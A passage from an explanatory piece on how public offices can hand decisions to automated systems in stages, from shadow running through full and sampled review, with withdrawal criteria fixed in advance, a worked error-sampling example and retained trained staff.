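Software can also calculate time already served and warn the judge when a sentence exceeds the legal maximum. Both Robbins and his critics could accept its use for these tasks.

### Handing over in stages

An office with good reason to automate a decision can do so in stages. It can start with shadow running, in which the system produces decisions but the office doesn't act on them. If the system does well enough, the office moves to full review, in which a person reviews every decision. This stage should include test cases with known answers, because it tests the review as well as the system.

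In the next stage, sampled review, the system decides most cases alone, and staff check a random sample as well as all the cases it defers. Staff could also decide a small random share of cases without the system, so that the office keeps a current human error rate to compare with the machine's. Moving from one stage to the next should depend on results, not on a date or a number of cases. Different kinds of case can be at different stages, so an office might sample its age checks while still reviewing every case of suspected fraud.

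The office should decide before launch what would make it withdraw the system. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 1%, checks 300 random decisions a month, and will return to full review if it finds eight or more errors. If the error rate stays at 1%, the chance of a false alarm in any month is about 1%. If the rate rises to 3%, the office has about a two-thirds chance of detecting the change in the first month and a 90% chance within two. A single very serious error, such as a fatal prescription, should lead the office to suspend that kind of decision at once.

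Managers who wait until something goes wrong before deciding whether to withdraw a system may find reasons to keep it if it saves money, as HMRC did after its child benefit pilot. An office also can't withdraw a system if it has already dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work. It has to keep enough trained staff to resume making the decisions, and count their wages as part of the cost of automation.
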